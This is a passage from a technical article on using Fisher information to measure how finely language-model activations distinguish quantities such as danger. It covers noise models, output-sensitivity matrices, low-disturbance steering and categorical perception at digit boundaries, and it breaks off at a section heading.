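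For example, an activation with two coordinates might shift by (3, 4) when danger rises by one unit. Noise of variance 1 in each coordinate gives I = 3² + 4² = 25, so the threshold at d′ = 1 is 0.2 units of danger. This measures only how far the activation moves. The variance of 1 was arbitrary, and a variance of 4 would have given I = 6.25 and doubled the threshold for the same network.

Berardino and colleagues avoided the arbitrary scale by predicting only ratios of thresholds. For a given layer and photograph, they computed the image changes to which the layer was most and least sensitive. The assumed variance affects both predicted thresholds equally, so it cancels in their ratio. They then measured how large each change had to be for people to see it. Early layers of VGG16, an object-recognition network, matched human sensitivity better than deeper layers did. *Discriminating image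 representations with principal distortions* (Feather, Lipshutz and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to compare several networks at once, again with a measure that doesn't depend on overall scale. Neither study tested whether noise is equal across coordinates, so when a layer predicts human vision badly, either the layer or the noise assumption could be at fault.

### Variation across contexts

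The noise can also come from nuisance variation, such as differences in wording, topic and setting between prompts at the same danger level. Researchers then compute Σ from the spread of the activations across those prompts. The resulting threshold is the smallest change in danger that a linear readout can detect when the wording and topic are unknown. *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Variance-Invariance-Covariance Regularization* (2023) offers some precedent for placing the randomness in the input. It found that networks with noisy inputs resembled the ordinary deterministic network more closely than networks with internal noise did, although it did not test changes of wording.

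Suppose that across contexts the first coordinate has a variance of 1 and the second a variance of 16, with no correlation between them. The shift of (3, 4) now gives

I = 3²/1 + 4²/16 = 9 + 1 = 10,

and the threshold rises from 0.2 to 0.32 units. The second coordinate responds more strongly to danger than the first, but it also changes so much with context that it supplies only a tenth of the information. The best readout changes too. Under equal noise its weights are in the ratio 3 to 4, and under context noise they are in the ratio 3 to 0.25.

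The Fisher information depends on which contexts are sampled. Suppose that 12 of the 16 units of variance in the second coordinate come from differences between topics, and 4 from wording within a topic. If danger shifts the activations equally in every topic, a readout that handles a single topic has I = 9/1 + 16/4 = 13. Two teams studying the same model and the same danger scale could therefore correctly report different resolutions if one used questions about household chemicals and the other used questions on every subject.

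Context can also move the activations in the direction (3, 4), just as a change in danger would. If this movement has a variance of ε = 0.1 in squared danger units, the formula I₀/(1+εI₀) for noise that mimics the signal gives 10/(1 + 0.1 × 10) = 5, and the threshold rises again, to 0.45 units. A likely cause of this movement is that rewording a dangerous situation slightly changes how dangerous it is. An ε of 0.1 corresponds to prompts that differ from their intended level by about 0.32 units, which seems small on a ten-point scale. The activations alone don't show whether the prompts differ in danger or the model responds to irrelevant wording, so careless prompt writing can look like poor resolution in the model.

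### What happens when the coordinates change

Equal noise has a more serious problem than its arbitrary scale, which is that I can change even when the model's predictions don't. Suppose we multiply the first coordinate by ten and make the next step of the computation divide it by ten before using it. The predictions stay the same for every prompt, but the shift changes from (3, 4) to (30, 4), and equal noise of variance 1 gives I = 900 + 16 = 916 instead of 25.

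Context noise does not have this problem, because stretching the coordinate also stretches its spread across prompts. The first coordinate's variance goes from 1 to 100, and I is still 900/100 + 16/16 = 10.

| Noise model | I, original coordinates | Threshold | I, first coordinate × 10 | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal, variance 1 | 25 | 0.20 | 916 | 0.03 |
| Context, variances 1 and 16 | 10 | 0.32 | 10 | 0.32 |
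| Context, plus ε = 0.1 along the signal | 5 | 0.45 | 5 | 0.45 |

The stretching can also change where on the danger scale a model seems to blur distinctions. Suppose that higher up the scale, one more unit shifts the activation by (1, 6) instead of (3, 4). With equal noise, the Fisher information is 37 there and 25 lower down, so the model appears to separate the more dangerous cases better. In the stretched coordinates, the ranking reverses, with 136 higher up and 916 lower down. With context noise that has the same variances at both levels, the figures are 3.25 higher up and 10 lower down in either set of coordinates. Someone who looks for blurred regions using equal noise may therefore find them in places that depend only on how the model happens to store its numbers.

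Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, makes the general argument that any invertible linear recoding of the activations leaves the model's behaviour unchanged if later layers compensate for it, so the behaviour gives no reason to prefer one set of coordinates over another. When Picozzi applied random recodings of this kind, measures of agreement between models based on distances between activations got steadily worse, while measures based on the models' outputs stayed constant to machine precision.

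We can't interpret a resolution figure without knowing its noise model. If the noise model assumes equal noise on every coordinate, the figure also depends on the choice of coordinates. Using the trained network's own coordinates makes the figure well defined for that network, but gives no reason to think that a difference of 1 means the same thing on every coordinate or in every layer.

### Randomness in the output

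A language model does have one genuine source of randomness. It ends its computation with a probability for every possible next token, and normally draws one token according to those probabilities. We can treat the drawn token as the noisy response and the activation, h, as the unknown quantity. Bell (2026), in *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, writes the resulting Fisher information matrix as

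F = E[ ∇ log p(y|h) ∇ log p(y|h)ᵀ ],

where y is the next token, ∇ log p(y|h) is the column of derivatives with respect to each coordinate of h, and the average is over tokens drawn from the model's own probabilities. For a variable that shifts the activation by f′ per unit, the output Fisher information is f′ᵀF f′. Recoding the activations doesn't affect it. If we stretch a coordinate tenfold, the slope along it grows by a factor of ten and the derivative with respect to it shrinks by the same factor.

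This quantity limits how well someone who sees only the next token could detect the change. Suppose the model, asked whether a situation is dangerous, answers "yes" with probability p and "no" otherwise. The information is then p′²/(p(1−p)), where p′ is the change in p per unit of danger. If p is 0.5 and rises by 0.1 per unit, the information is 0.01/0.25 = 0.04, and the threshold at d′ = 1 is 5 units. The same model could have a threshold of 0.32 units under context noise, because an activation can separate danger levels well even when one token reveals little about it.

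Output Fisher information can also be zero for a variable that a probe reads easily. If a long description of a chemical accident ends with a request to repeat a given word, the next token may not depend on how bad the accident was. The measure applies to one position in the text, and the accident's severity may still affect later tokens.

### Rounding and injected noise

The "tiny numerical errors" mentioned at the start arise because computers store numbers with limited precision. In bfloat16, a common format for running language models, 1.00012 becomes 1.0, as *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) illustrates. Rounding also makes the result of a long sum depend on the order of the additions, and that order can change with the number of requests the hardware processes together. As Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM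 Inference* describes, this is why commercial models can give different answers to the same prompt even when they are set to pick the most probable token every time.

If we used these errors as the noise, the threshold would show which differences survive the hardware's arithmetic. It would usually be extremely small, since *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) found that batch size hardly affects activations on the prompt. Rounding matters more when it is drastic. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) found no collisions between prompts in Llama 3 and Qwen models when activations were stored with 8 bits per number. With 4 bits, which allow only 16 values, some prompts did collide, mostly in the deeper layers. Even this rounding is deterministic, so repeating the measurement doesn't separate activations that it has merged.

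Researchers can also add noise on purpose. Goldfeld and colleagues added Gaussian noise to every hidden unit, during and after training, so that mutual information would be finite. A network that recognised handwritten digits made about 50 errors without noise and 51 with noise of standard deviation 0.1. It made 86 errors at 0.2 and about 2,200 at 0.5. A wide range of noise levels was therefore harmless, and each level gives a different value for the mutual information. In *Attractive and Repulsive Perceptual Biases Naturally Emerge in Generative Adversarial Inference*, Jeon, Choi and Kwon (2025) found that injecting more noise into a network that reconstructs images of tilted stripes made errors in the reconstructed tilt systematically larger.

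*The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) distinguishes such noise, which is part of how the network operates, from noise that researchers add only to measure something. Adding equal noise to a recorded copy of the activations is the second kind. It gives no information beyond JᵀJ, because it amounts to the same equal-noise assumption and depends on coordinates in the same way.

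The most concrete answer is injected noise that limits a real observer. Bell studied systems that add Gaussian noise to stored activations so that an attacker can't work out which prompt produced them. One design concentrated the noise in 128 chosen directions of Mistral-7B's activations. An attacker who picked the closest candidate prompt by ordinary distance was right only 7% of the time, compared with 93% to 95% for simpler designs that disturbed the model's predictions just as much. But an attacker who knew the noise covariance, and measured distance with Σ⁻¹ as in the formula for d′, was right 100% of the time. Kriegeskorte and Wei make the same point about neurons, where ordinary distance reliably indicates discriminability only if the noise is equal in all directions.

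### Is a change of wording really noise?

Context noise avoids the problem of coordinates, and it fits the question of whether one can read danger from a model's activations. But it is debatable whether it is noise. The same wording always shifts the activations in the same way, and the model may have good reason to respond to the wording. For example, a frightened message about fumes is some evidence that the person is already breathing them. The activations also identify the exact wording, so a later layer could in principle work out the resulting shift and subtract it. If an observer did this perfectly for every prompt, there would be no noise left, and the Fisher information would be infinite again.

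Even in a deterministic network, shifts in the activations can act as noise for a monitor. A monitor here is a probe run on a model's activations during use to flag dangerous requests. It applies the same weights and cut-off to every prompt, including prompts in wordings that nobody tested, so a shift it can't predict does as much damage to its accuracy as a random one. Similarly, what neuroscientists record as noise can include the effects of context and of the animal's internal state, and Kriegeskorte and Wei note that some of the variability may be part of the brain's computation.

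This reply justifies context noise only for finding the threshold of a linear monitor that has no separate knowledge of the context. The model's own later layers may do better, just as a readout that handled a single topic in the example above had 13 units of information instead of 10. So a high threshold is good evidence that a simple monitor would confuse two danger levels, but weak evidence that the model does.

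The spread of wordings across danger levels also matters. If the prompts at higher levels also sound more urgent, the effect of urgency goes into the slopes f′ instead of Σ, and a probe that seems to detect danger may be detecting tone. Using the same range of wordings at every level keeps that effect in the noise.

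## How much does a small internal change alter the model's output?

Researchers can use output Fisher information to predict how much a small change in an activation alters the next-token probabilities. This measure treats the randomly drawn next token as the noisy response, so they can calculate it from the network's derivatives without estimating a noise covariance from prompts.

### From logits to activations

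For every token in its vocabulary, the model computes a number called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits z into probabilities:

p_i = e^(z_i) / Σ_j e^(z_j)

The log-probability of a drawn token y is therefore z_y − log Σ_j e^(z_j). Its derivative with respect to the logit z_k is 1 − p_k if k is the drawn token, and −p_k otherwise. The column vector of these derivatives is e_y − p, where e_y has a 1 in the drawn token's position and zeros elsewhere.

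The Fisher matrix is the average of this column times its own transpose. Since e_y averages to p, and e_y e_yᵀ averages to a matrix with p on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, the result is

E[(e_y − p)(e_y − p)ᵀ] = diag(p) − ppᵀ.

If the logits change by a small amount a, the corresponding quadratic form is

aᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)a = Σ p_i a_i² − (Σ p_i a_i)²,

which is the variance of the logit changes, with each token weighted by its probability. Raising every logit equally gives zero, as it should, because the softmax probabilities stay the same. A very improbable token contributes little unless its logit changes a great deal.

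To get from logits back to activations, let J be the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of every logit with respect to every activation coordinate. A small activation change δ alters the logits by about Jδ, so the Fisher matrix for the activation is

G = Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J.

This is the matrix F from the discussion of noise, written in terms of quantities that the network computes.

### What the matrix predicts

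The matrix G predicts the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's next-token probabilities before and after the change. For two distributions p and q,

KL(p‖q) = Σ p_i log(p_i/q_i).

This is zero if the distributions are identical, and it grows as tokens drawn from p become easier to recognise as not coming from q. If q comes from the same logits shifted by a, substituting the softmax formula gives

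KL(p‖q) = log Σ p_i e^(a_i) − Σ p_i a_i.

Now expand the exponential to second order. With m for the weighted average of the logit changes and s for the weighted average of their squares, the right-hand side becomes log(1 + m + s/2) − m, which is approximately (s − m²)/2. That is half the variance found above, so

KL ≈ ½ δᵀGδ.

The layers between the activation and the logits are nonlinear, so Jδ only approximates the logit change. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026), which uses this matrix to measure how much each input token influences a prediction, explains why G still gives the KL divergence exactly to second order. The KL divergence is smallest at δ = 0, so the term containing the network's curvature vanishes there. The remaining error shrinks with the cube of the step size, and halving a small step roughly halves the relative error.

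We can measure one direction without computing all of J, which has about 600 million entries for a layer with 4,096 coordinates and a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens. Forward-mode automatic differentiation runs the model once, computing each intermediate number and how fast it changes as the activation moves along δ. The pass ends with Jδ, the rate of change of each logit, and δᵀGδ is the weighted variance of those rates.

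### A yes-or-no answer

Suppose that, in the yes-or-no question about danger, each additional unit of danger raises the logit of "yes" by 2 relative to the logit of "no". If "yes" has probability p, the variance of the logit changes is 2² × p(1−p).

| Probability of "yes" | Output Fisher information | Threshold at d′ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 unit |
| 0.9 | 0.36 | 1.7 units |
| 0.99 | 0.04 | 5 units |
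| 0.999 | 0.004 | 16 units |

The output Fisher information is 25 times lower at p = 0.99 than at p = 0.5, even though the difference between the logits grows at the same rate. If that difference varies across wordings with a standard deviation of 1, a monitor that reads it has a linear Fisher information of 4 at both points. The model can therefore distinguish values internally as finely when its answer is confident as when it is uncertain.

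The threshold of 5 units at p = 0.99 also can't be taken literally. If danger fell by 5 units, the logit difference would fall by 10 and the probability of "yes" would drop from 99% to about 0.4%, which is easy to notice. Even for a change of one unit, the formula gives a KL divergence of 0.020 in either direction, while the exact values are 0.011 for an increase in danger and 0.042 for a decrease.

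### Does the prediction hold in real models?

Picozzi tested the formula on 11 language models with 125 million to 1.5 billion parameters, changing activations a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through each network. For each of 99 combinations of model, depth and prompt, Picozzi calculated the predicted change, ½δᵀGδ, before altering the activations, and then measured the actual KL divergence. The ratio of measured to predicted change had a median of 1.000 and ranged from 0.948 to 1.224, with no fitted constant. Any correct second-order formula will match the measurements if the steps are small enough, so the result mainly confirms that the calculation is numerically sound at practical step sizes.

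Removing a whole feature is a less artificial change. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few learned directions, called features. Picozzi removed single features from the activations of Pythia-410M in 303 interventions and compared the KL divergence predicted using G with the measured one. Their rank correlation was 0.997, an improvement on the already good 0.896 from ranking the features by how active they were.

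The predictions get worse for larger changes. In another experiment, Picozzi used G to predict how much more one steering method would disturb the output than another, as a ratio. The measured ratio averaged 92% of the predicted ratio for the smallest interventions, but 76% for interventions ten times as large.

### Most directions hardly matter

Two activation changes of the same length can have very different effects on the output. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured this in *FishBack* by computing G for 100 contexts at each of four layers of GPT-2 Small. They compared G with the closest matrix that treats all directions equally, and the difference was more than 97% of the size of G at every layer.

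They also calculated an effective number of dimensions, which would equal k if the sensitivity were spread evenly over k directions. The median was 18 out of 768 at layer 3 and 131 at layer 11. In Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B it was 3 to 6 out of 4,096, but the approximation for these larger models kept just 50 directions, so the result could not exceed 50.

These counts depend on the coordinates used for the activations, as thresholds under equal noise do. They are still useful because people who steer models normally add vectors in the model's own coordinates.

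An experiment that replaced activations supports the same conclusion. In *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?*, Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues (2026) split the activations of seven models into components and searched for small sets of components to keep. They kept the equivalent of 73.0% of the components when choosing those that reproduced the activations, but only 6.6% when choosing those that preserved the model's predictions. The squared error of the activations reduced to 6.6% was 96% of the original activations' total variance, yet the models' accuracy fell by only 0.8 percentage points. Much of the variation that a probe can detect may therefore have almost no effect on the next token.

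### Steering with less disturbance

If directions differ this much, a steering vector should avoid the sensitive ones where possible. Let q be the direction in which some concept score rises fastest. Among all changes that raise the score by a given amount, the one with the smallest predicted KL divergence is proportional to G⁻¹q. This has the same form as the best readout weights, Σ⁻¹f′, with output sensitivity G in place of the noise covariance Σ.

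Wang and colleagues tried this on three verb inflections, such as turning "run" into "runs". They compared methods when each gave the target form the same probability, and measured how much each changed the probabilities of all the other tokens. On GPT-2 Small, the median change from five existing methods was 1.4 to 6.5 times as large as the change from their own method. The highest figure is for a method that often failed to reach the target probability, so it covers only the cases where that method succeeded.

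Replacing G with the identity matrix, and changing nothing else, isolates G's contribution. This replacement made the disturbance 1.3 times as large on GPT-2 Small, and 1.8 and 2.5 times as large at the early and middle layers of Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B. About three quarters of the way through the two larger models, the advantage of using G was no longer statistically significant.

Picozzi applied a similar method to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users regardless of the truth. In instruction-tuned models with fewer than 2 billion parameters, the method disturbed unrelated prompts 8 to 74 times less than ordinary steering did for the same average change in sycophancy. Sycophancy matters for safety, but this result concerns the side effects of steering and doesn't show how finely the models distinguish degrees of sycophancy.

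Steering requires only a good direction from G, which is easier to get than an accurate KL divergence. In a synthetic model, Wang and colleagues took steps typically 82 to 1,183 times longer than the range over which their theorem guarantees the KL estimate. The computed direction was still almost identical to the exact best one, with a median cosine similarity of at least 0.997. A discrimination threshold depends on the size of the output change, so successful steering is weak evidence that thresholds from G are accurate.

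### From tiny steps to real changes of wording

Real prompts differ by whole words, which are large steps for a formula based on derivatives. In *Prompt Geometry*, Cavanagh, Hirst and colleagues (2026) tested how well output Fisher information works for steps this large. They wrote 200 messages to a bank's chatbot and made 50 versions of each by replacing a single token, which gave 10,200 prompts per model. They varied the embeddings, the vectors that represent the tokens at the model's input, rather than an activation at a middle layer.

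For every pair of versions of a message, they calculated the distance √(δᵀGδ), where δ is the difference between the two embeddings. They then compared the ranking of the pairs by this distance with their ranking by a symmetric version of the KL divergence between the two outputs. The table shows the rank correlation, averaged over the 200 messages.

| Distance | Qwen3-0.6B | GPT-2 Small |
|---|---|---|
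| Ordinary distance between embeddings | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Output Fisher, G from one prompt | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Output Fisher, averaged over both prompts | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Output Fisher, added up along the path between them | 0.84 | 0.91 |

The last row uses six points on the straight line from one prompt's embeddings to the other's. Using eleven points on a subset of the Qwen3 messages raised the correlation further, from 0.83 to 0.87. The sensitivity changes a lot along the line. Near the middle, where the embeddings don't correspond to any real token, the typical distance estimate was about 1.6 times its value at the ends in Qwen3 and about 4 times in GPT-2.

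Replacing "you" with "Vous" in the message "someone stole my card can you shut it down" made Qwen3 reply in French, the largest change in output among the 50 edits. This edit ranked second by distance along the path, but 26th by distance calculated from the original message alone. Across all messages, G from the original message predicted the effects of edits about as well as ordinary distance in Qwen3 (0.22 against 0.21) and better than ordinary distance in GPT-2 (0.35 against 0.06).

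Most of the improvement comes from following the model's derivatives along the path, and less from the Fisher weighting. When Cavanagh and colleagues used the same path but measured changes in the probabilities by ordinary distance, the correlation in Qwen3 was still 0.81. The method doesn't save computation, because it takes six forward-mode passes per pair, while running the edited prompt once gives the exact answer. But it does provide evidence that local sensitivities, added up over enough points, account for most of the effect of a larger change.

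### Changes of meaning and changes of wording

The output can change a lot without a change in meaning. A paraphrase might make the model begin its reply with "This" instead of "That", and output Fisher information counts this the same way as a switch from "yes" to "no". Tanvir and Zhong (2026), in *Fisher-IRG*, tried to separate the two kinds of change. They took 1,800 sentences and gave each one 10 variants with the same meaning and 64 with a different meaning.

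The first comparison paired paraphrases with variants that changed the meaning, where both had moved the activation about equally far from the original. In four language models, the variant that changed the meaning had at least twice the KL divergence of the paraphrase in 6% to 24% of these pairs. The distance an activation moves is therefore an unreliable guide to its effect on the output, though this count leaves out cases where the paraphrase had the larger effect.

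They then averaged the output Fisher matrix over each set of variants and looked for directions v that maximise

vᵀF_changed v / vᵀ(F_same + εI)v,

where the small number ε prevents division by zero. This picks out directions to which the output is more sensitive around the altered sentences than around the paraphrases. To test 16 such directions, they replaced that part of a sentence's activation with the corresponding part from one of its variants. Across seven language models, the average KL divergence was 3.79 when the variant had a different meaning and 0.003 when it was a paraphrase. But replacing everything outside the 16 directions with material from an altered sentence still gave 2.04, so the directions contain only part of what distinguishes the meanings.

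Using only these directions raised accuracy slightly, from 87.3% to 88.5%, when the model had to pick a paraphrase out of a set with five altered sentences. The ratio also doesn't order the meanings. Tanvir and Zhong made changes such as turning a doctor into a nurse or a pharmacist, so we can't tell from their results how finely a model distinguishes levels of a quantity such as danger.

### Following one variable

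The matrix G covers every possible direction of change, but a question about danger concerns only the direction in which the activations move as danger increases. Mabrok (2026), in *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, gives the general formula for restricting G to a surface of activations. For a single variable θ, the surface is a curve h(θ), and the result is the earlier formula for output Fisher information, with the curve's slope h′(θ) as f′:

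I_out(θ) = h′(θ)ᵀ G h′(θ).

For example, the activation might again shift by (3, 4) per unit of danger. Suppose later layers raise the logit of "yes" relative to "no" by 0.4 per unit of the first coordinate and 0.2 per unit of the second. This relative logit then rises by 3 × 0.4 + 4 × 0.2 = 2 per unit of danger, and at p = 0.5 the output Fisher information is 1. If the 0.2 were −0.3 instead, the two contributions would cancel and the output Fisher information would be zero, although a probe would find the same shift in the activations.

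Researchers can apply the formula by estimating h′ from prompts at neighbouring danger levels and running one forward-mode pass along it. Ideally, they should do this separately for each prompt and then average the information, because averaging the activations first can overstate it. Suppose half the prompts at some level give "yes" a probability of 0.99 and the other half 0.01. Their average activation could give "yes" a probability of 0.5. In the yes-or-no example, the output Fisher information would be 1 at that average activation, but only 0.04 for each actual prompt.

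Measuring the effect of a single variable takes little computation. Wang and colleagues found that forward-mode differentiation conflicted with the optimised code that runs large models, but they got the same derivative from the difference between two partial runs. Finding the main directions of the whole matrix took much more computation, equivalent to about 280 partial runs per case. All of these calculations require access to the model's internal values, so outsiders can't do them on a model whose developer keeps its weights private. The experiments described here used models with at most 16 billion parameters, and most of the direct tests of the KL formula used models with fewer than 2 billion.

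The restriction to one token is harder to overcome. Cavanagh and colleagues had to switch off Qwen3's reasoning mode so that the next token would be the start of the reply. A model that reasons before answering might begin the same way at every danger level and reach different conclusions several hundred tokens later. Researchers can add up the information over the tokens of a longer reply, which takes more computation, or ask a question that the model has to answer in one word.

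A single yes-or-no answer can mark only about three steps along the whole danger scale, however sharp the model's internal distinctions are. Adding up √I_out along the scale gives the number of d′ = 1 thresholds that the answer covers, and this total is exactly π if the probability of "yes" rises from 0 to 1 without ever falling. In the yes-or-no example, going from p = 0.5 to p = 0.99 takes 2.3 units of danger but covers only 1.4 thresholds, because the information falls as the model becomes more confident.

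## Do networks sharpen distinctions at category boundaries and blur them inside?

In 1957, Alvin Liberman and colleagues played people synthetic speech sounds that changed in equal steps from "ba" to "da". Listeners told two sounds apart more easily when one was a "ba" and the other a "da" than when both were versions of "ba", even though the physical difference was the same. Psychologists call this categorical perception. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal (2020), in *Categorical Perception*, list similar findings for musical intervals, for colours between blue and green, and for morphed photographs of familiar faces.

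A language model that learns to refuse unsafe requests also has to sort a continuous range of requests into two groups. If this training affects activations the way learning English affects hearing, the model will distinguish finely between borderline requests but represent clearly unsafe ones similarly. A monitor that uses those activations could then flag unsafe requests well but rank them poorly by severity.

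Categories compress differences in human perception without erasing them. Early theories of categorical perception held that people hear only the label, which would make two versions of "ba" almost impossible to tell apart, but listeners did better than that even in the first experiments. We should therefore expect any similar effect in a network to be a matter of degree.

### Category information and code information

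Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal explain categorical perception by comparing two kinds of Fisher information. The first concerns the labels. Let P(y|x) be the probability that a case with value x belongs to category y, and let P′(y|x) be its slope. The category Fisher information is

F_cat(x) = Σ_y P′(y|x)² / P(y|x).

This measures how quickly the probabilities of the labels change with x, and it doesn't depend on the network. The second, the code Fisher information F_code(x), is J(θ) from the earlier formulas with x in place of θ, calculated from the network's noisy activations.

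*Category learning in deep neural networks*, by the same two researchers, relates both quantities to what the activations R reveal about the category Y:

I[Y,R] = I[Y,X] − ½ ∫ (F_cat(x)/F_code(x)) p(x) dx

Here I[Y,R] is the mutual information between category and activations, I[Y,X] is the information that the exact value of x gives about the category, and p(x) is how common each value of x is. The integral is the information lost to noise. The formula is an approximation for layers with many units or little noise, where there are far fewer underlying variables than units.

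The ratio makes sense if we think of a later layer as estimating x from the activations. At best, its errors have a variance of about 1/F_code. An error of size ε changes the label probabilities, with a KL divergence of about ½F_cat ε² (the same second-order formula as for the next-token probabilities). Averaged over the errors, this is about ½F_cat/F_code. An error therefore changes the label probabilities a lot near a category boundary and very little where every nearby case has the same label.

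Classifiers usually train on the cross-entropy loss, which penalises a network for giving the correct label a low probability. Averaged over all cases, the cross-entropy includes the information loss given by the formula above, so efficient training should keep this information loss small. A network with unlimited capacity could do this by raising F_code everywhere. If F_code is limited, the information loss is smallest when F_code is raised most where F_cat is large.

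### A two-category example

Suppose the probability p that a request counts as unsafe follows a logistic curve, p = 1/(1 + e^(−k(x−b))), where b is the boundary and k sets the steepness. The slope of this curve is kp(1−p), so

F_cat = [kp(1−p)]² × (1/p + 1/(1−p)) = k²p(1−p).

This peaks at p = 0.5, where it equals k²/4. With k = 2, it falls from 1 at the boundary to about 0.04 at p = 0.99, as the output Fisher information did for the yes-or-no answer. The formula is the same, but p is now the true probability of the label instead of the probability the model assigns to it.

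A limit on F_code can produce categorical perception. Suppose that half the cases are at p = 0.5, where F_cat is 1, half are at p = 0.99, where F_cat is 0.04, and F_code can average no more than 10. Setting F_code to 10 for both groups loses ½ × ½ × (1/10 + 0.04/10) = 0.026 natural units of information. The loss is smallest, at 0.018, when F_code is proportional to the square root of F_cat, which makes it 16.7 at the boundary and 3.3 inside the category. The discrimination threshold is then about 2.2 times as high inside the category as at the boundary.

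The theory predicts where a network should be more sensitive, but the size of the effect depends on what the limit is. If the limit is on how much information the network's activations carry about the input, the 2025 paper finds that F_code should equal F_cat. In this example, that would make the threshold inside the category five times as high.

If cases in one category are more spread out along the scale than cases in the other, F_cat peaks slightly off the boundary, inside the more spread-out category. For two bell-shaped distributions of moderately different widths, the shift is small.

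### Experiments on trained classifiers

To compute F_code, the 2025 paper added independent noise to each unit in each network's last hidden layer. As with Poisson neurons, the variance of the noise was proportional to the unit's average output. Because the noise was independent, F_code is a sum over units and can be calculated exactly.

One network, with two hidden layers of 32 units, learned to sort points in a plane into three overlapping groups. After training, F_code was greatest at the boundaries between groups, and the most sensitive direction ran straight across them. A larger network, with two hidden layers of 256 units, learned to recognise handwritten digits. The researchers used a separate network to generate 31 images that gradually turned a 4 into a 9. Over ten training runs, F_code was on average highest around the point where the larger network's answer switched from 4 to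 9.

Like danger, such a morph has no natural unit, so a peak could also appear because the images changed faster near the middle. The 2020 study helps to rule this out. Along a morph from 4 to 9, the distances between activations for neighbouring images were fairly even before training and peaked at the boundary only after training.

That study used cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two activations. Across 1,650 morphs between pairs of digits, the peak appeared in all three hidden layers and was more pronounced in deeper ones. In a network that classified photographs of cats and dogs, the early layers were sensitive to details such as a tongue sticking out. The last hidden layer clearly separated neighbouring images only when they were on opposite sides of the cat–dog boundary. Cosine distance closely followed F_code in the later digit experiment, but the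 noise there was independent between units. Variation in wording would shift many coordinates of an activation together, and nobody has shown that cosine distance is a good substitute for F_code in that case.

Other groups have found similar stretching. In *Neural networks learn to magnify areas near decision boundaries*, Zavatone-Veth, Yang and colleagues (2023) measured how much a network enlarges a small region of its input space, which amounts to assuming equal noise on every coordinate. In a 34-layer image classifier, the enlargement was greatest near decision boundaries, including ones that the network had misplaced. There was no such enlargement between three correctly classified images of the same class. A network trained without labels, using Barlow Twins, had a similar pattern around the boundaries of a probe fitted afterwards. SimCLR, another label-free method, produced no clear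 pattern.

The stretching can also differ between layers within a network. Brandon, Chadwick and Pellegrino (2025), in *Emergent Riemannian geometry over learning discrete computations on continuous manifolds*, trained small networks to make a yes-or-no judgement about each of two inputs and then combine the judgements, for example with "and". Hidden layers stretched the space around the boundary for each input, but the output layer stretched it only where the combined answer changed. When the inputs were noisier during training, the internal representation was less curved and the output probabilities changed more gradually. This fits the logistic example, in which a smaller k means a lower peak.

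### A peak is not inevitable

Panahi, Nazerian and Pezeshki (2026), in *Dynamics to decision*, show that a perfectly trained classifier can be equally sensitive everywhere just before it converts its logit to probabilities. They consider two equally common classes whose cases form Gaussian clouds of the same size and shape. The best possible logit under cross-entropy is then a linear function of the input. In the logistic example it is k(x−b), whose slope is the same everywhere, so only the conversion to probabilities makes sensitivity peak at the boundary. Training the same classifier with squared error instead makes the logit's sensitivity peak too, without moving the boundary.

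Panahi and colleagues prove that the sensitivity of hidden layers peaks near the category boundary under certain conditions, which a trained network may not meet. They also fine-tuned a small network so that its hidden layers became much more sensitive near the boundary, and its accuracy barely changed. Accurate classification therefore doesn't show whether a network has compressed the differences inside its categories.

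The two theories are compatible because they make different assumptions. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal's argument requires noisy activations and some limit on F_code. Panahi and colleagues analyse networks without noise, where a straight-line code loses nothing. Language models compute deterministically and are trained on cross-entropy, so evidence for a peak in their hidden layers has to come mostly from measurement. The image experiments suggest that added noise isn't essential in practice. When Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal trained digit classifiers without it, the separation between categories still grew with depth, though slightly less.

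### Digit boundaries in six language models

Cacioli (2026), in *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, looked for the effect in language models, using numbers as the continuous variable and the change from one digit to two, or from two to three, as the boundary. The six models, with 3.8 to 9.2 billion parameters, were instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3, Mistral, Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Phi-3.5, plus the base version of Llama 3.

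Cacioli put each number into four sentences, such as "Approximately {N} cases were observed", and averaged the number's activations over the four sentences at each layer. Cacioli then measured the cosine distance between every pair of averages within a layer, and compared how well two formulas predicted the ranking of these distances. The smooth formula used the difference between the logarithms of the two numbers, since models tend to place large numbers closer together. The other formula added 1 to this difference whenever the two numbers were on opposite sides of the boundary.

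The table gives the gain in rank correlation from adding the boost, averaged over the main layers of each model. Each range covers all six models.

| Values | Boundary tested | Gain from the boost |
|---|---|---|
| 4 to 20 | 10 | 0.023 to 0.087 |
| 70 to 130 | 100 | 0.162 to 0.476 |
| 11 to 19 | 15 (control) | negative in every model |
| 130 to 170 | 150 (control) | 0.012 to 0.042 |
| −20 to 100 °C | about 22 °C, cold to hot | −0.069 to −0.009 |

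At both 10 and 100, the boost improved the prediction at all 15 to 23 main layers in every model. For the numbers around 10, whether a pair straddled the boundary explained 5% to 27% of the variance in distance beyond what the logarithms explained, depending on the model. The distance from 9 to 10 was 1.4 to 2.3 times the average distance between other neighbouring numbers. At 15, the corresponding ratio was close to 1.

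The larger gain at 100 is harder to interpret because the smooth formula left far more room for improvement there. The numbers from 4 to 20 span a factor of five, so the smooth formula already predicted their distances well, with best correlations of 0.60 to 0.93. The numbers from 70 to 130 span less than a factor of two, and the formula reached only 0.14 to 0.44. The small gains at 150 also make it a less clear control than 15. Cacioli suggests that the effect of the boundary at 100 may extend to 150.

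### Learned categories or written form?

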